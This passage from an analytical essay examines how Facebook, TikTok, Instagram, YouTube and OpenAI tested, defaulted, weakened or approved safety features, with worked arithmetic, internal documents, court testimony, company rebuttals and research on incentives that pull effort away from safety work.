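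Even when Facebook approved a demotion, a post's score could make it useless. The company could halve the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, according to Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post report on internal documents. Suppose a typical post near the top of a feed scores 500. A post with a billion points would still have 500 million after halving and would stay in first place. Demotion therefore worked on ordinary posts but failed on those the algorithm ranked highest. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working". A cap on scores would have avoided the problem, as would a rule that moved a post down a fixed number of places.

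Experiments sometimes favoured safety too. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. When the company finally set the weight of an angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. Their activity on Facebook, which managers had worried would fall, did not change.

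### The TikTok holdout group

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, because such videos could be harmful in clusters. By early 2022, 90% of American users had the safer feed. TikTok withheld it from the other 10%, a holdout group of about 15 million people, according to an August 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek report, which the newsletter post *The Headline Shook Me* (2026) reprints in full. The experiment ran for up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

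The evidence is a confidential 14-page review that TikTok staff wrote in March 2023, after Businessweek asked about the death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok's system had randomly put his account in the holdout group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. The reviewers examined 7,563 videos that TikTok had shown him in his last two weeks. They found that 73% had themes such as mental health struggles or sadness over a break-up but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them.

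The review explained the decision to withhold the feature as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", or daily active users, and other core metrics, according to Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was routine and meant to check whether safety changes were working as intended, and that the company had since refined how it runs such tests. Both explanations may be accurate, because a holdout group can be used to measure a feature's effect on core metrics and to check whether it works as intended.

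The review cannot show that the safer feed would have saved Nasca. TikTok told Congress in 2023 that it did not believe use of the platform had caused users to die by suicide. A comparison of what the two groups saw would be better evidence of whether the feature worked. Two senators asked TikTok for those results in August.

There is a good case for holdout groups in general. Without one, a company can't tell whether a protection still works after the first few weeks, or whether it has backfired, as some do. A team also needs a group without the safety feature to show that the feature pays for itself over a year. And a company that releases a feature to 90% of users at once, with the rest as a holdout group, protects far more people than one that spends six months on a small trial first.

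The objection is strongest when the company already has good reason to think the feature prevents serious harm. Medical researchers, who face a similar problem, generally ask for consent, have outsiders review the plan and stop a trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. Nasca did not know he was in an experiment. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal conceded that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but objected that TikTok had included minors and had focused on engagement, "trying to put the price tag on safety". A former leader of one of TikTok's trust and safety teams told Businessweek that such tests are common in the industry, but that this test group was much too large and the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

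The sample-size formula supports the complaint about scale. If TikTok's users visited as often as those of the invented app, TikTok could detect a fall in visits of about 0.08% with a holdout group of 15 million, or about 0.23% with a group of 1.5 million. The extra 13.5 million people would therefore mainly help the company detect very small changes in use. If the safer feed greatly reduced runs of similar videos, TikTok could detect this with a far smaller group, because it logs the videos it serves.

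TikTok's reviewers recommended shrinking the group of users who go without the protection to below 1%, and keeping the same people in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. According to an update to the review, a group a tenth of the original size would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the protection. The shorter period would limit the risk to each person, but it would make slow effects on habits or health almost impossible to measure.

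New York has since added the experiment to its lawsuit against TikTok. TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some of its tests leave part of its traffic on "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

The state also alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people, including teenagers, a version of its Algo Refresh tool that did nothing. According to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026), these users believed they had reset their recommendations, while TikTok compared their time on the site and their effect on ad revenue with those of users who had the working tool. A placebo has a scientific use here because it separates the effect of a new feed from the effect of pressing a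 button, but these people had asked for help with their feeds. A product manager at TikTok objected that the feature was supposed to give users transparency and control: "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

### What longer tests find

A two-week test can get even the direction of an effect wrong, because people change their habits slowly. Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang demonstrated this with search advertising in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). To study "ads blindness", the tendency of people who have seen poor ads to stop looking at ads, they showed groups of users different ads over a long period and then showed everyone the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned earlier.

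In a hypothetical case, a search engine shows 10% more ads and at first earns 10% more. Over several months, its users learn to ignore ads and click on each one 12% less often. Revenue falls to 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of its original level, a loss of about 3%, but a company relying on a two-week test would have kept the extra ads. Google used its research on this effect to halve the ad load on its mobile search pages, and the researchers argued that focusing on user satisfaction could leave long-run revenue unchanged or higher.

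The same thing could happen with a safety feature that makes people visit less often but also less likely to quit. Suppose the feature cuts visits per user by 0.5% and lowers the share of users who leave each month from 2.0% to 1.9%. Ignoring new users, total monthly visits would return to the level expected without the feature after about five months and be 0.7% above it after a year. A team relying on a guardrail test in the first two weeks would reject the feature, even though a year-long holdout would show that it increased visits.

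The platform staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop believed that ranking by quality has this delayed benefit, but some safety features may not. A break reminder, for example, might annoy people as much after a year as it did in the first week.

A large public test of alternative feeds offers some independent evidence. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that a classifier identified as showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insulting or outraged posts. Two others replaced political posts,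 one with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties. The fifth added news from credible outlets.

When the researchers pooled the results for all five alternatives, an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a small change, but the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. Earlier experiments with Meta, including one that minimised reshares, found no effect on polarisation. So the fixes that Facebook's staff proposed for reshares may have reduced misinformation without making people less hostile to each other.

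The changes reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. A company that used time spent as a guardrail could therefore accept or reject the same changes depending on which platform it owned. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. Since people take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, Stray and colleagues think these figures reflect settled habits.

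They also expect that hostility would fall more if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, because people would then have a reason to change what they post. This kind of experiment can't test that, because it changes what participants read but not which posts the rest of the platform rewards. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, and may have moved some of the time they stopped spending on Facebook and Reddit there.

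## Safety features that are off by default, hard to find or limited to some users

A safety feature that reduces visits too much to pass an experiment as a default can often pass as an option, because so few people turn options on. One example is Take a Break, an Instagram tool that reminds people to stop scrolling. Meta's analysts determined that an opt-in version would have no impact on time spent or revenue, according to *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief by school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The brief gives only one side's case, but if its account is right, the opt-in version would not lead many people to spend less time on the app.

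### The arithmetic

The average protection per user is roughly

*P* = *a* × *k* × *e*

where *a* is the share of users who have the feature on, *k* is the share of those who don't dismiss it, and *e* is the benefit to each person who follows it. Designers mostly work on *e*. But doubling the benefit of a feature that 0.2% of people use helps no more than getting another 0.2% to use it.

At the August 2026 trial, former Meta data scientist George Volichenko said that two in every 1,000 teenage users had Take a Break switched on. His team also found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users both switched it on and took the break, The Next Web reported. Out of a million teenage users, that makes 2,000 with the tool on and at most 1,650 who took a break. The two figures come from separate counts, but together they suggest that *k*, the share of teenagers with the tool on who took the break, was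 no more than about 80%. If 1,650 teenagers each scrolled for 10 minutes less a day, the average reduction across the million would be about one second a day.

If Instagram had turned the reminder on for everyone, half had switched it off, and four-fifths of the rest had swiped it away, the average saving would have been 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 minute. That is 60 times the average saving from the opt-in reminder, even though people would have ignored the default one far more often. Teenagers who seek out such a tool may need it more than others do, but they would have to benefit 60 times as much for the opt-in reminder to save as much on average.

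### Take a Break

Meta had reason to expect low use. According to the school districts' brief, its own 2019 research found that people had trouble finding its tools. The company's main earlier response to compulsive use was a display of time spent, and by March 2020 staff knew that its totals were wrong. They considered removing the display but kept it, partly because removing it without a replacement would have hurt Meta's credibility with mental health groups.

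Before Take a Break came out in December 2021, the team responsible wanted to test it as a default for new teenage users. Managers refused because they saw the default as a "one-way door", meaning that switching it off later would look bad. Their worry was realistic, but the refusal kept the team from measuring the default's downsides.

Volichenko joined Instagram's wellbeing team in April 2022. His colleagues argued for making the reminder a default for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*. Staff also feared that if use fell sharply, several levels of managers would have to explain the drop to their superiors. When Volichenko raised the low adoption figures, his manager told him not to worry, because the team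 existed partly to protect the company in coming lawsuits. This is one former employee's account of a private conversation, given under oath.

In public, Meta's Adam Mosseri cited a different figure, writing in December 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That percentage covers only teenagers who had already turned the reminders on, so it could be accurate even if hardly anyone used them. Mosseri acknowledged in court that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. He called the early usage "disappointingly low" but said it had since improved significantly.

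On cross-examination by Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, Volichenko agreed that the adoption figure represented hundreds of thousands of teenagers and that the reminder would not suit everyone. A teenager who opens the app fifty times a day for two minutes at a time may have a serious problem and never trigger the reminder, even if it were on by default. Stekloff also asked whether a communication about the tool had been a sham. Volichenko said it was accurate and the team had reached its goal, but that the goal was not ambitious enough.

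Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer, told the jury that the Take a Break reminder was "designed to fail", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*. He compared it to an airbag that drivers must switch on every time they get into the car. He also objected that users could dismiss it with one tap, a problem that remains even when it is on by default.

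Meta has since switched Take a Break on by default in Teen Accounts, which it introduced in 2024. In 2025 the company said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions. That figure covers a package of settings, which under-16s cannot loosen without a parent's permission. It is strong evidence that the settings stay on, but it doesn't show how many teenagers stop scrolling when the reminder appears.

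Other optional tools on Instagram had similarly few users, although the figures vary a good deal between documents.

| Optional Instagram feature | Share using it, from the school districts' brief | Share using it, from the 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | 0.45% | 0.2% (Volichenko); 1.8% (internal documents) |
| Quiet Mode, which silences notifications | 0.26% of users | 8.7% (internal documents) |
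| Hidden like counts | 3.48% of young users | Not reported |
| Parental supervision | 0.38% of young users | Not reported |
| Limits on strangers' comments and messages | 0.08% of young users | Not reported |

The figures probably cover different groups of users and different periods. Even by the highest figure, 8.7%, more than nine in ten users lack the protection.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

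A safety feature that is on by default may still achieve little if users can easily dismiss it. In March 2023, TikTok announced a default 60-minute daily screen-time limit for every user under 18, but a teenager who reached it could enter a passcode and keep watching.

Kentucky's complaint against TikTok cites the company's own tests of its screen-time tools, in which average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The drop was 1.4%, well below the 5% that TikTok's leaders had been willing to accept. The complaint also quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok replied that the state had picked misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context.

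An average reduction of a minute and a half per user per day is disappointing for a tool called a limit. But if only two in every 1,000 users turned on an opt-in tool, each of them would have to cut their use by 750 minutes a day, or twelve and a half hours, to produce the same average reduction.

### Project Daisy

In Project Daisy, Instagram's trial of hiding like counts, users could see the totals on their own posts but not on other people's. Instagram announced the test in April 2019, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it was meant to "depressurize" the app, especially for young people. Internal documents also mention improving the company's reputation, according to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center that draws on files leaked by Frances Haugen.

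For six weeks at the end of 2019, Instagram gave the prototype to 12% of its monthly users. Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Ad clicks fell by 0.9%, although the number of ads shown in the feed did not measurably change. On annual revenue of $10 billion, a 1% loss would be $100 million a year, with a range of $10 million to $190 million. Time spent fell by 0.29%, according to the school districts' brief. Teenagers liked and commented less, but their time spent and number of visits did not fall significantly.

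Hiding likes had modest benefits. People in the test cared less about likes and were less likely to compare their counts with other people's. A later internal study, based on a survey of about 100,000 people, found that hiding likes reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts) by 2% overall. But users lost one way to find popular posts. One said he might read a meme with a hundred thousand likes but would otherwise scroll past it.

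Facebook ran a smaller version in Australia. Teenagers there benefited much as they had on Instagram, but older users hardly did. The research team recommended dropping the Facebook version because likes were not a top concern for most people. Teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so a benefit to them would barely change the average across all users. A version for teenagers alone might have preserved that benefit with little downside.

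For Instagram, the researchers tentatively recommended a launch in March 2020, calling it "a judgment call" and citing the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. That launch did not happen, and in a later document, the options under consideration were to launch the feature with changes or block it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021 Instagram released the feature as an option that users had to turn on.

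According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, Mosseri told reporters that hiding likes had affected how people felt and used the app much less than Instagram had expected. He also said that opinions were sharply divided. Instagram said it was therefore letting people choose. The districts instead quote an internal message that described Daisy as "pretty negative to FB metrics", and a colleague who considered it one of the best-supported ways to improve well-being on Instagram.

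Instagram probably chose the default for financial reasons. It could have hidden the counts and let people switch them back on, which would also have given everyone a choice. The main difference is that far more people would have had their counts hidden, and Instagram would have lost more ad clicks. The research partly supports Mosseri, since a 2% improvement is small and the company's own researchers were unsure. The modest results made the default easier to defend, but neither they nor the researchers' doubts explain why Instagram chose it.

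Meta left hidden like counts off by default, which removed most of the benefit. If the 3.48% of young users who turned the setting on each had the average 2% reduction in negative comparison, the reduction among all young users was about 0.07%. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states has since made hidden like counts the rule for teenagers.

### Private accounts for teenagers

On a private Instagram account, only approved followers can see what the owner posts. In autumn 2019, a Meta researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, and nearly all thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended making accounts private by default for all teenagers. The researcher also recommended limits on tags, mentions and group messages from strangers, because many of these still reached private accounts. The school districts' brief describes what happened to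 the proposal over the next five years.

Meta asked its growth team, which works on increasing the number of users, to estimate the effect of private defaults. By spring 2020 the team had forecast a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Another internal estimate was that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. Over a year, that is about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented for every teenage user lost. Unwanted messages range from spam to sexual harassment, so not all of these interactions would be seriously harmful, but even 1% of them would be about 20 million a year.

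In April 2020 Meta decided to keep the existing defaults. The reason given in an internal note was that tighter defaults would stop new users from forming good connections with people they did not yet know. This concern is reasonable for a social app, because a newcomer with no followers may soon leave. However, the districts allege that managers had already made the decision and asked the researchers for "a story" to justify it.

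The proposal came back that August with support from Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams. The growth team opposed it, predicting that Instagram would have 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. Meta did not launch it.

In March 2021 Meta announced that it would block adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them. It also introduced private accounts that year, but only for new users under 16. Teenagers who already had accounts kept their old settings. The new users saw a screen asking them to choose between public and private, with private already selected. According to the districts, Meta expected this screen to produce fewer private accounts than making the accounts private automatically.

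In February 2022 Meta staff found that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults, partly because the message block did not cover senders whose age the company could not predict. Meta did not make all teenagers' accounts private until it began introducing Teen Accounts in September 2024.

A default for teenagers also depends on knowing who is a teenager, which adds a fourth factor to the formula. Meta has estimated internally that 30% to 40% or more of teenagers are registered as adults. If the share is 35% and Meta detects none of them, a perfect protection would reach only 65% of teenagers, even if every recognised teenager kept it on.

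Meta says the districts rely on selective quotes. When similar delays came up in another filing in February 2026, Meta spokeswoman Liza Crenshaw pointed to Teen Accounts and said the company had spent "over a decade" listening to parents and researching child safety, according to Firstpost's *Instagram questioned over years-long delay in teen safety measures* (2026). That answer doesn't explain why a 2019 recommendation took five years to implement.

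### Controls that people find but that do little

Some users find a control and use it, but it has little effect. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 audit by the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. The button sent a different one of YouTube's own feedback signals for each group of volunteers, except for a comparison group, where it sent nothing. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos to each group.

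Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. The "Dislike" and "Not interested" buttons prevented only 12% and 11%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is a fair defence, but a user who clicks "Not interested" under a distressing video may well expect it to do more.

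In 2023, a newer experiment by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, one of the designers of GroupLens, had a more favourable result. They created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. The "Not interested" button worked best. It removed 88% of such videos from the home page on average, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. The accounts pressed the button repeatedly and had no other interests, which may explain much of the difference from the results of Mozilla's volunteers. The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know the button existed.

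Fairplay's 2025 audit of Instagram, described earlier, found similar weaknesses in tools for teenagers. Besides the 30 tools rated red, the auditors found 9 that worked with limitations and only 8 that worked as Meta had described. Meta responded that the audit misrepresented how its tools work, and that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. The audit's findings and Meta's claims about teenagers' experience could both be right, because a few strong defaults can improve the average teenager's experience even if most other tools fail.

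### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 with its main protections on by default. The company automatically places people in it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT for Teens is the ordinary chatbot with added settings, instructions and classifiers, not a separate app or model.

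Teenagers get a sensitive-content filter that they cannot turn off. OpenAI's rules for under-18s also bar the chatbot from using romantic language, implying that it has feelings or engaging in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. The teen version adds reminders to take breaks and to work through homework instead of asking for answers. Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when the app closes, and can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

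The Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested these protections and published the results in October as *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, although it had also done so before the launch, and it generally did not give out methods of self-harm.

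Several other features were easy to get around or rarely appeared. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting the word "@study" from the message box. With the tutoring mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of 80 runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all of them. The testers were trying to get ChatGPT to do the work, whereas a real student might sometimes accept help with it instead. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in very long single chats. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three-hour sessions saw none.

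The default also missed teenagers who had registered as adults. Testers used accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age in its answers, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. A parent who saw such an answer might reasonably assume that the protections were on.

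Child psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a hotline, a professional or another source of help. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers to these prompts before the new teen settings launched and 23% after, but the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The settings did not necessarily cause either change, because the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of tests.

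The sharpest disagreement is over parental alerts. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts, then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and later added this to its help page. It also said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

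The institute still held that alerts depend on a long history of worrying messages. It pointed out that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than three hours, but it did not say how many. The accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, which fits OpenAI's explanation as well as the institute's. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day and then send a single explicit message. Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, a parent who links the accounts during an emergency would get no alerts for the first three hours.

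Alerts also require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts, and the teenager can undo the link at any time. The Youth AI Safety Institute warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published before the tests, that parental controls on social media fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If families linked their ChatGPT accounts as rarely as they used Instagram's optional supervision, even a flawless alert system would cover about four in every 1,000 teenagers.

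## Who inside a company can approve, weaken or end a safety feature

A protective default often needs the agreement of several departments, and one department's opposition can outweigh the others' support, as apparently happened with the proposal to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default.

Suppose five departments must all approve a feature before it ships, and each approves 80% of proposals. If they decide independently, about 33% of proposals (0.8⁵) pass. Real departments often object to the same proposals, so the true share would be higher, but adding another department can't raise it.

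A reviewer also usually risks less by refusing. If a lawyer approves a filter that later hides a newspaper's articles, her colleagues will know who approved it. But if she refuses it and people keep seeing self-harm posts, nobody is held responsible for the missing filter because the harm has many causes. Former Meta data scientist George Volichenko described a related fear at Instagram, where managers would have had to explain why use had fallen sharply.

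Companies have good reasons for such reviews. A ranking change can affect billions of people, and the engineers who designed it may know little about libel law or foreign elections. But the burden of proof can become very heavy. Several Facebook employees told Roose and colleagues that they often had to show that a fix for a problem like misinformation would not anger powerful partisans or slow the company's growth.

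### How bonuses move effort away from safety

A safety feature that nobody vetoes can still fail because nobody has a reason to spend time on it. The economics paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how to pay a worker who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure.

Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how he divides them. His manager asks for 20 hours on features that increase visits and 20 on safety. He tries the best ideas first, so the first 20 hours on each task are worth $200 an hour to the company and any further hours are worth $50 an hour. With this split, his week is worth $8,000 to the company.

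The company can measure his growth work but not the harm he prevents, so it adds a bonus of $10 for every hour of growth work. Because each hour of safety work now costs him $10 in lost bonus, he moves all his time to growth and works four extra hours to earn more. His growth work is now worth 20 × 200 + 24 × 50 = $5,200, up from $4,000, so the bonus looks like a success. But without the safety work, his week is worth $2,800 less than before, even before subtracting the $440 bonus.

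An employee's pay is *F* + *bm*, where *F* is his salary, *b* is the bonus rate and *m* is the hours he spends on growth, the measured work. An hour of either task tires him equally, so he gains *b* by moving an hour from safety to growth. In this simple model, even a tiny bonus is enough to make him stop working on safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Another of their solutions is to put hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. Creating a dedicated safety team does this, but the team usually needs other teams to build and release its features. A company can also close a safety team more easily than it can end a duty shared by every engineer.

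The example assumes that the engineer doesn't care which task he does. Many people join safety teams because they care about safety, and they may keep working on it even if it slows their careers.

### Common Ground and Eat Your Veggies

Facebook's attempt to become less divisive in 2017 and 2018 involved dedicated teams and a long list of reviewers. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reconstructs the attempt from internal documents and interviews. The company already had evidence of a problem. According to a 2016 internal presentation on political groups in Germany, 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so because of Facebook's recommendation tools.

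Chris Cox, then chief product officer, championed the work. Common Ground, a task force of engineers and researchers from across the company, did some of it. Its members focused on how people vilified their opponents, and decided not to try to change people's beliefs or stop them from arguing. Under one proposal, moderators could move an argument, such as a fight about vaccines between two members of a parenting group, to a temporary subgroup. Another was to recommend a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. The team warned in mid-2018 that its proposals might reduce engagement. It called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that they required Facebook to "take a moral stance".

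New Integrity Teams elsewhere in the company had narrower assignments, such as reducing spam, fake news and clickbait. They found that a small group of hyperpartisan users caused a disproportionate share of the bad behaviour. In the United States, they also found more such accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left, so even demoting clickbait headlines affected conservative content more than liberal content.

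Engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments had to approve every significant change to ranking these teams proposed. Employees called the process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments could not agree, they took their arguments to Mark Zuckerberg. Negative reviews from the policy team ended work on a classifier for extremely polarised content, and the process also stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

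Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, joined Facebook in January 2017 to lead News Feed's Integrity Team. His team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users favoured disproportionately. The ranking counted every like, share and comment, so ten people who each reacted to 1,500 posts had as much influence as 1,000 people who each reacted to 15. Some hyperactive accounts were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that bots or people working in shifts ran them. Data scientists thought the change could also help defend Facebook against campaigns like Russia's in 2016.

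Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other senior executives objected. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became super-sharers to sell cookies. The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked them not to bring him something like that again.

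Suppose one post scores 100, a rival post scores 80, and the full version would take 50 points off the first. The first post would then fall below its rival. At a fifth of the strength, it would lose only 10 points and stay ahead.

Kaplan also had more serious arguments against the changes. A few engineers were proposing to change how far political posts would spread among billions of people, most of whom would never know. Kaplan considered efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people familiar with his comments. The right was already accusing Facebook of bias. An internal investigation had not substantiated a prominent claim, but changes that mainly reduced the reach of conservatives would still have deepened the distrust. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the reviews, thought it reasonable to worry that overzealous engineers might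 let their politics influence the site.

Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he had approved some changes to improve civic discussion, and that in other cases he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. He said he did not remember the Girl Scout example but had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The concern was valid, because a rule based only on how active people are would affect a paid troll and a volunteer organising help after a flood in the same way.

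A rule can affect one party more than another without being biased. If one party's supporters share more clickbait, any effective rule against clickbait will reduce their reach more. Uribe pointed out that proposals like his disproportionately affected conservatives in the United States, while the opposite was true in other countries. Reviewers who considered only American politics could refuse a feature that would have helped users elsewhere. Uribe left within the year, frustrated by this narrow focus.

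Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for integrity, gave the company's full reply in *Investments to Fight Polarization*. He argued that the article had used "a couple of isolated initiatives" to suggest that Facebook did not care, and had ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed. He said Facebook had restricted the groups it recommended, reduced clickbait and hired more than 60 fact-checking partners, sometimes at the expense of revenue. He described Eat Your Veggies as a response to valid criticism that technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses of their products.

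Rosen's list is good evidence that integrity work often survived the reviews. But it also includes the 2018 News Feed change, which Facebook's own researchers found had rewarded outrage. He did not discuss Sparing Sharing, so his reply does not show whether an 80% cut was reasonable.

In September 2018 Facebook reorganised the News Feed team, and managers told staff that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted to see hostile posts about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress those posts unless they broke a specific rule. A year later Zuckerberg defended a similar principle, saying "You can't impose tolerance top-down".

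Cox left several months after the reorganisation, following disagreements over encrypted messaging. Common Ground disbanded, and its remaining supporters had no senior advocate. Cox's departure probably contributed to the end of Common Ground, but he had lost most of his fights over these features before he left. The Integrity Teams survived, perhaps partly because spam and fake accounts are easier to count than hostility and have fewer defenders.

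### Correct the record, hate bait and the 2020 election

Facebook's policy executives were still blocking integrity features in 2020. Employees proposed expanding "correct the record", a tool that notified people who had shared false claims about Covid-19. The expanded tool would also have told users when they had interacted with other kinds of false news and directed them to a fact-check. According to Roose and colleagues, policy executives vetoed it because they feared that most notifications would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing websites.

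Another Facebook team built a classifier to find and demote "hate bait", posts that stay within the hate-speech rules but provoke many hateful comments. After the policy team concluded that broader use would mainly affect right-wing publishers, Facebook applied the classifier only to groups and not to pages, which publishers use.

Rosen disputed both accounts, saying that neither political concerns nor a fall in use was the reason Facebook shelved the projects. He said that "correct the record" had been less effective than hoped, and that Facebook had chosen other ways to reduce misinformation. He also said that using the hate-bait classifier on pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that enemies could reduce a page's reach by spamming it with abuse.

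His objection to the hate-bait classifier is good, because a publisher with a large public page can't easily control who comments, whereas a group's moderators can remove troublemakers. That difference would justify treating groups and pages differently even if nobody had considered politics. The claim about "correct the record" is harder to assess without figures from the Covid version. Political and technical objections may also have been connected, since a reviewer who dislikes a feature's political effects has a reason to look harder for technical problems.

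Facebook could also approve a change quickly. Days after the November 2020 election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims of fraud were spreading widely. He agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers. This made large outlets such as CNN and The New York Times more visible, and hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. The change was part of emergency plans that staff had spent months preparing.

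Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who ran News Feed, said Facebook would study them even if it rolled them back. Facebook reversed the changes that December.

A temporary measure can be easier to approve because reviewers don't have to accept its long-term drawbacks. There was also a principled reason to end this one, since a secret score gave Facebook a great deal of power over which publishers people read, and publishers would have struggled to challenge its mistakes. Facebook could have published the criteria and tested a milder permanent version.

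### What responsible-AI staff report

Interview studies suggest that other companies have these obstacles too. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. Many of the practitioners worked at organisations that acted on AI harms only after pressure from customers, journalists or regulators. They also said that companies judged products and staff by measures such as revenue, which did not suit responsible AI work.

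*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with technology workers who were responsible for bringing AI ethics into products. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was hard to quantify, while the companies rewarded progress on metrics, much as in the multitask model. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on in their work. These conditions made raising a problem a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

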